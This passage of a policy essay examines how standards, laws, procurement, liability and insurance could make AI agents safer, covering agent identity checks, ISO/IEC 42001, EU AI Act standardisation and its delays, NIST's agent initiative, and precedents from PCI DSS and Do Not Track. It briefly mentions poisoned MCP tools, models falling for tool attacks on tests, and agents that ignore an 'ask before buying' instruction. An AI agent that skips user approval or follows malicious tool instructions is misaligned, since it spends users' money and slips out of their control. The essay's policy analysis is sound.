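Services could refuse agents that don't identify themselves. Chan and colleagues compare this to the way browsers flag websites without HTTPS. Refusing an agent limits the harm it can do, even if its developer won't cooperate. If the largest shops and banks accepted only agents with valid credentials, most developers would have a strong reason to support those credentials.

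An agent that a service refuses can pretend to be human. To keep it out, the service might have to ask all its customers to prove that they are people. South and colleagues use Australia's age limit for social media as an example. Checks that require an ID or a face scan may also block agents that people want to use, so South and colleagues suggest admitting agents linked to verified users. That would help those users, but it would require even more people to verify their identity.

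If an agent used the same ID for every search, booking and purchase, anyone who combined the records could learn a great deal about its user. To protect the user's privacy, Chan and colleagues suggest that an agent could reveal only that a real person is responsible for it, or that a trusted intermediary could hold the person's name in case of legal action. Criminals and governments would both want the intermediary's database.

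Identity checks would also exclude people who lack a suitable ID. Someone whose disability makes websites hard to use may depend on an agent, and would lose access if the agent lacked a recognised credential. Hobbyists might not be able to afford certification that large AI companies could easily pay for.

Services could reduce these burdens by asking for more proof only as the stakes rise. A shop could let any agent read its prices, require a signed spending limit for a purchase, and demand a verified identity only for dangerous goods. To sell a $172 printer, the shop needs to know that the buyer authorised the payment, and it can confirm this without a face scan.

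## Can governments use standards to make AI agents safer?

A law could require shops to check an agent's spending limit before selling it anything, but shops would need to agree on a format so that agents could present the limit. A standard can supply that format, and the law gives shops a reason to use it. The EU has combined laws and standards in this way for decades, for products such as toys and lifts. For AI, though, governments have mostly backed standards for how companies manage their systems, which barely cover the messages that agents send.

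### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

MCP is an interoperability standard, so a developer can test a server by sending it requests and checking the form of the replies. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management standard. It requires a company to adopt a policy on AI, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its systems and keep reviewing its procedures. An outside auditor can then certify the company.

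In January 2025, Anthropic received a certificate showing that an auditor had approved how the company manages AI. The certificate doesn't show whether Claude asks the user before deleting a calendar. One certified company could include approval screens and another could leave them out, as long as each had assessed the risk and recorded its reasons.

Safety standards for products can be more definite. In *Standard Setting*, Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022) give the example of food, where experts can set a lead limit that any laboratory can check. They doubt that experts can set similar numbers for high-risk AI, because the field is so varied and lacks decades of experience with the same products.

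These standards can support one another. For example, a company's risk procedures might lead it to require the user's approval for every payment. A product standard could then set a test for the approval screen, and a protocol could send the user's signed answer to the shop.

### Four ways to put pressure behind a standard

| Route | Why a company would follow the standard | Example |
|---|---|---|
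| Legal presumption | Regulators presume that it obeys the law | The EU's harmonised standards |
| Procurement | It wants to sell to the government | US rules for software suppliers |
| Liability or insurance | It would pay less when something goes wrong | Ohio's defence for companies with good security |
| Voluntary guidance | It finds the advice useful, or customers ask for it | NIST's publications on agents |

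Governments can promote standards through their purchasing rules without passing a new law. A software bill of materials lists a program's components so that a buyer can check them for known flaws. In *Position*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) credit a US executive order and later purchasing rules with making such lists a common requirement. A similar list for an agent could give the name and version of every MCP server it uses, which would make it much easier to find the agents affected by a malicious server. But purchasing rules can change quickly. In January 2026, the White House withdrew its common security requirements for software suppliers and left each agency to set its own. Purchasing rules also have little influence over products that governments don't buy, such as personal shopping agents.

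Courts and insurers can also put pressure on those products. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies that follow a recognised cybersecurity standard a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company sells insurance linked to AIUC-1, its own standard for AI agents. Insurers pay for failures, so they have a direct interest in finding out which precautions work. But they need a long record of claims to find out, and agents haven't been around for long.

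### How a standard gains legal force in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest product requirements on "high-risk" AI, such as systems that rank job applicants or control medical devices. The Act describes the results that developers must achieve and leaves most technical details to harmonised standards. A standard goes through six steps:

1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, requests a standard and sets a deadline. It made its main request for the AI Act in May 2023.
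2. Experts write a draft. For AI they work in JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations. They need a consensus, and the committee doesn't pay them.
3. The standards bodies of European countries comment and vote on the draft. This is called the enquiry.
4. The same bodies hold a final vote on the revised text.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
6. The Commission checks the standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

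Only the last step gives the standard legal force. From then on, regulators must presume that a company following the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof, so a regulator that disagrees has to show that the company broke the law. A company can instead demonstrate compliance in another way, but then it doesn't get this presumption.

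EN 18286, on quality management, was the first of these AI standards to be finished. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and the Official Journal cited it on 14 October, almost three and a half years after the request. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for organisations in any sector that provide AI systems.

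ISO/IEC 42001 already covered similar topics, but its aims and definitions don't match the Act's, so the Commission asked for a new standard, EN 18286. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 may have done much of the work needed to meet EN 18286, but the certificate doesn't create a legal presumption that the company complies with the Act.

### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The Commission first asked for the standards by April 2025. A presentation published by the Council of the EU shows that CEN and CENELEC missed that date and that a new request in mid-2025 set a later deadline. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the Commission's representatives blamed a shortage of technical expertise for the delay. It's hard to find specialists who will spend years on unpaid committee work when AI companies are competing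 to hire them.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on delayed AI standards if the enquiry went well. They would then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). This gets standards published sooner, but with problems that reviewers have already pointed out.

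The standards still weren't ready for the high-risk rules, most of which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, the EU postponed the rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The EU's stated reasons were late standards and guidance, and the slow appointment of national authorities.

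A company that dislikes a law could therefore benefit from delays in the standards committee, even if it did nothing to cause them. The Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" when standards are late, but legislators changed the dates instead.

Systems on the market before the new dates can generally stay there without meeting the new requirements, unless their design changes significantly. This exception could be hard to apply to agents. An MCP server can add a payment tool overnight, letting a connected agent make payments without any change to its model or code. If regulators don't count that as a significant design change, an agent could become much more dangerous while remaining exempt.

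### Do the EU's standards cover agent protocols?

The Commission requested standards in ten areas: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. None of them is about how agents connect to tools or to each other.

Many agents will fall outside the high-risk rules. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. For example, the high-risk rules would cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but normally not a calendar assistant.

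Even for high-risk agents, the draft standards address only part of the problem, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). The Act is mostly designed for distinct products with stable risks and a clear division of roles among companies. An agent may choose its tools as it works and pass tasks to other companies' agents, so it's less clear what the product is or who is responsible for it.

The Act could still affect how developers use MCP. MCP only recommends that clients log tool use, but the developer of a high-risk hiring agent will need logs to comply with the Act. The Act could also make MCP's recommendations on human oversight binding for such developers. This is probably the most direct way for the Act to make agents safer, but it will apply only to high-risk uses, and not before December 2027.

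ETSI, the third official European standards organisation, has done work closer to agent protocols. Flaherty reports in *ETSI forms group for AI agents* that ETSI set up a committee on sharing data between systems, partly because agents will need open infrastructure to do this. The committee's work could help agents work together, but it wouldn't determine when an agent has to ask a person for approval.

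In October 2026, the Commission proposed cutting the average time to write a standard from six years to four. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the proposal would also allow wider use of outside technical specifications. That could in principle let EU rules build on a specification like MCP. Four years is still slow for this technology, since MCP has had five versions in two years.

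### What has NIST produced?

The United States has relied on voluntary guidance. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, sets out three pillars:

- supporting industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies
- encouraging open-source protocols that the community develops and maintains
- researching agent security and identity

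The initiative is as much about adoption as safety. NIST worried that unless agents were reliable and could work together, companies would face a fragmented market and customers would hesitate to adopt them. It also wanted to secure "U.S. dominance" of the technology.

By December, NIST's work on agents consisted mostly of consultations, drafts and advice. It had collected comments on agent security, planned listening sessions with industry and published a concept paper on agent identity. In October it published a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). In November it released a draft list of attacks on agents and defences against them, open for comments until 18 December (NIST, 2026). NIST doesn't present all of this work as part of the initiative.

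The list of attacks is useful because researchers currently disagree about what to count. Shared definitions would make it easier to tell whether a defence works or only does well on one team's test, but NIST can't make anyone adopt them. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the agency's guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed.

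The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which leads the initiative, has changed its name since the launch to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the centre will help industry write voluntary standards and oppose foreign regulation that it considers "burdensome and unnecessary". So it's unlikely to push for binding rules on agents.

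Congress doesn't seem close to mandating agent standards either. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 comparison by the news site Transformer, covers three proposals, none of which is law. They focus on evaluating models and blocking dangerous ones, not on how agents connect to tools. One of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models. That could lead companies to adopt standards for permissions and approval even if the law doesn't name any. A British mandate doesn't look close, because Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants an international agreement on human control of AI before a British AI bill.

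### Payment cards and Do Not Track

Payment card companies use penalties to enforce their security standard. In 2004, Visa, Mastercard and other card companies combined their security rules into one standard, called PCI DSS. For example, it forbids shops from keeping a card's three-digit code after a payment goes through. The card companies enforce the standard through their contracts with banks, which have their own contracts with shops. If a shop breaks the rules, the card company can fine the shop's bank, which can pass the fine on to the shop or stop processing its payments.

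Even with this pressure, many companies don't fully comply. Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, reported that 55.4% met every requirement in 2016 but only 27.9% did in 2019. Passing an assessment doesn't guarantee safety either. The American retailer Target passed one in September 2013, and within months thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from it.

Some evidence suggests that the rules help. In a 2011 survey by the Ponemon Institute, 64% of compliant organisations reported no card breaches in two years, compared with 38% of non-compliant organisations. But careful companies are more likely both to comply and to avoid breaches, so the standard may explain only part of the gap.

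The evidence for shifting liability is stronger. Chip cards are much harder to copy than magnetic stripes, but American shops had been slow to buy new card readers. In October 2015, the card companies changed their rules so that if a thief used a copy of a chip card at a shop that couldn't read chips, the shop usually had to cover the loss instead of the bank. Visa reported that by March 2019, counterfeit fraud had fallen by 87% at shops that had upgraded. Much of the remaining fraud moved online, where a chip doesn't help, so total fraud fell by much less, if at all.

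The new rule put the cost on the business that could fix the problem. There is no similar rule for poisoned tools in AI agents, since the makers of toolkits and frameworks have each said that checking is someone else's job. If the company behind the final app had to pay for the damage, it would have a strong reason to check tools itself or choose a framework that does.

Without penalties, a standard can be widely ignored, as Do Not Track was. In 2011, browsers began to offer a setting that added `DNT: 1` to every request, asking websites not to track the user. It was very easy to support, and millions of people turned it on. But in most places the law didn't require websites to obey it, and most ignored it.

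The W3C tried for more than seven years to turn the signal into a full standard, but advertisers and privacy groups couldn't agree on what counted as tracking. In 2012, Microsoft announced that it would switch the signal on by default, which let advertisers argue that it no longer reflected a user's choice. The W3C closed its working group in January 2019. Apple removed the setting from its browser soon afterwards because websites could use the signal to help identify people.

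A similar signal, Global Privacy Control, came out in 2020 and did better once it had legal backing. California requires many businesses to treat it as a request not to sell the user's data. In 2022, the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle a case brought by the state, partly over its failure to honour the signal. The two signals are technically very similar, so websites face more pressure to honour Global Privacy Control mainly because of the law.

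An agent that receives "ask before buying" in an A2A message can ignore it with little penalty, so the instruction is more like the browser setting Do Not Track than a card company's rule. Payment standards for agents may get enforceable rules sooner, because card companies already have contracts with most shops. MCP's maintainers have no such contracts and can't fine an app that skips approval.

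### Would an ISO for AI agents work?

Peter Cihon, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, made an early case for international standards in *Standards for AI Governance* (2019). Cihon argued that they could spread good safety practices around the world and build trust between countries and AI labs, and that trade rules and large customers could help enforce them. But Cihon worried that existing work at ISO and the engineering association IEEE concentrated on markets and ethics, and neglected safety in basic research.

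Wasi and colleagues propose a machine-readable file, which they compare to a nutrition label, with standard measures of an AI system's bias, energy use and data sources. Each country could set its own legal limits, and the standard would specify how to show that a system meets them. Because every country would read the same file, a small company wouldn't need a different assessment for each market.

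Their main precedent is the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. They argue that it succeeded partly because ISO 27001, a security management standard, gave companies a practical way to comply. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because ISO 27001 covers a company's procedures, while their labels would have to describe a model's behavior, which can change when it gets an unfamiliar request. The three proposed measures would also leave out much of the risk from agents, since a label could report all three accurately without mentioning that the agent can transfer money.

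Behaviour is also hard to measure. If a standard had allowed an agent to fall for at most 5% of tool attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 would have passed easily on Shaikh and Montaruli's test, while its predecessor, Opus 4.7, would have failed badly on the *COPEX* test. The two tests used very different attacks, so whether a model passed would depend largely on which test was chosen.

Wealthy companies could influence that choice. Wasi and colleagues acknowledge that large firms can use standards to keep out smaller ones, for instance by making compliance expensive. In the EU, a non-governmental organisation complained that big technology companies prevail in the committee JTC 21. The organisation also objected that the committee's members and minutes weren't public, according to the European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions.

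On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the standards properly before approving them. It still suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness. The Commission can reject a standard but doesn't control how CEN and CENELEC write it. In a letter, the European Commission (2025) said it was "not responsible" for what they produce.

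Anyone can watch the AAIF's technical committee, while the JTC 21 experts who write standards to support EU law can't reveal what they discuss. But the EU can reject JTC 21's work, and no public authority can reject the AAIF's. More open meetings would make JTC 21 easier to scrutinise, though they wouldn't help a small charity that can't afford to send an expert for three years.

### How a mandate can freeze a bad design

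A law can also force people to keep a bad design. Suppose a government had made MCP's original method for registering apps compulsory in the spring of 2025. The maintainers came to prefer a safer method that November, but companies would have had to keep using the old one until legislators changed the law. The failed OSI mandates show that a government may also choose a design that few people want to use.

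Laws can stay up to date by referring to the latest version of a standard. Nevada requires businesses that take payment cards to follow the current version of PCI DSS, so the legal requirement changes whenever the card industry updates its rules. But this also lets a private body change the law without a vote. If a law required the current version of MCP, two people at Anthropic would have a veto over part of that law. The EU instead cites a particular edition, such as EN 18286:2026, and reviews the next one before it gains legal force. This gives public authorities control over each change but slows updates.

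A law could instead require a result and leave the method open. For example, it could require that a service be able to verify a user's spending limit before it accepts a payment from an agent. Developers could then replace a weak signature method as soon as they found a better one. Such a rule is easiest to enforce when a regulator can test the result, for instance by sending an agent with a $200 limit to buy a $340 printer. A test is much harder to write for a requirement that agents resist malicious instructions.
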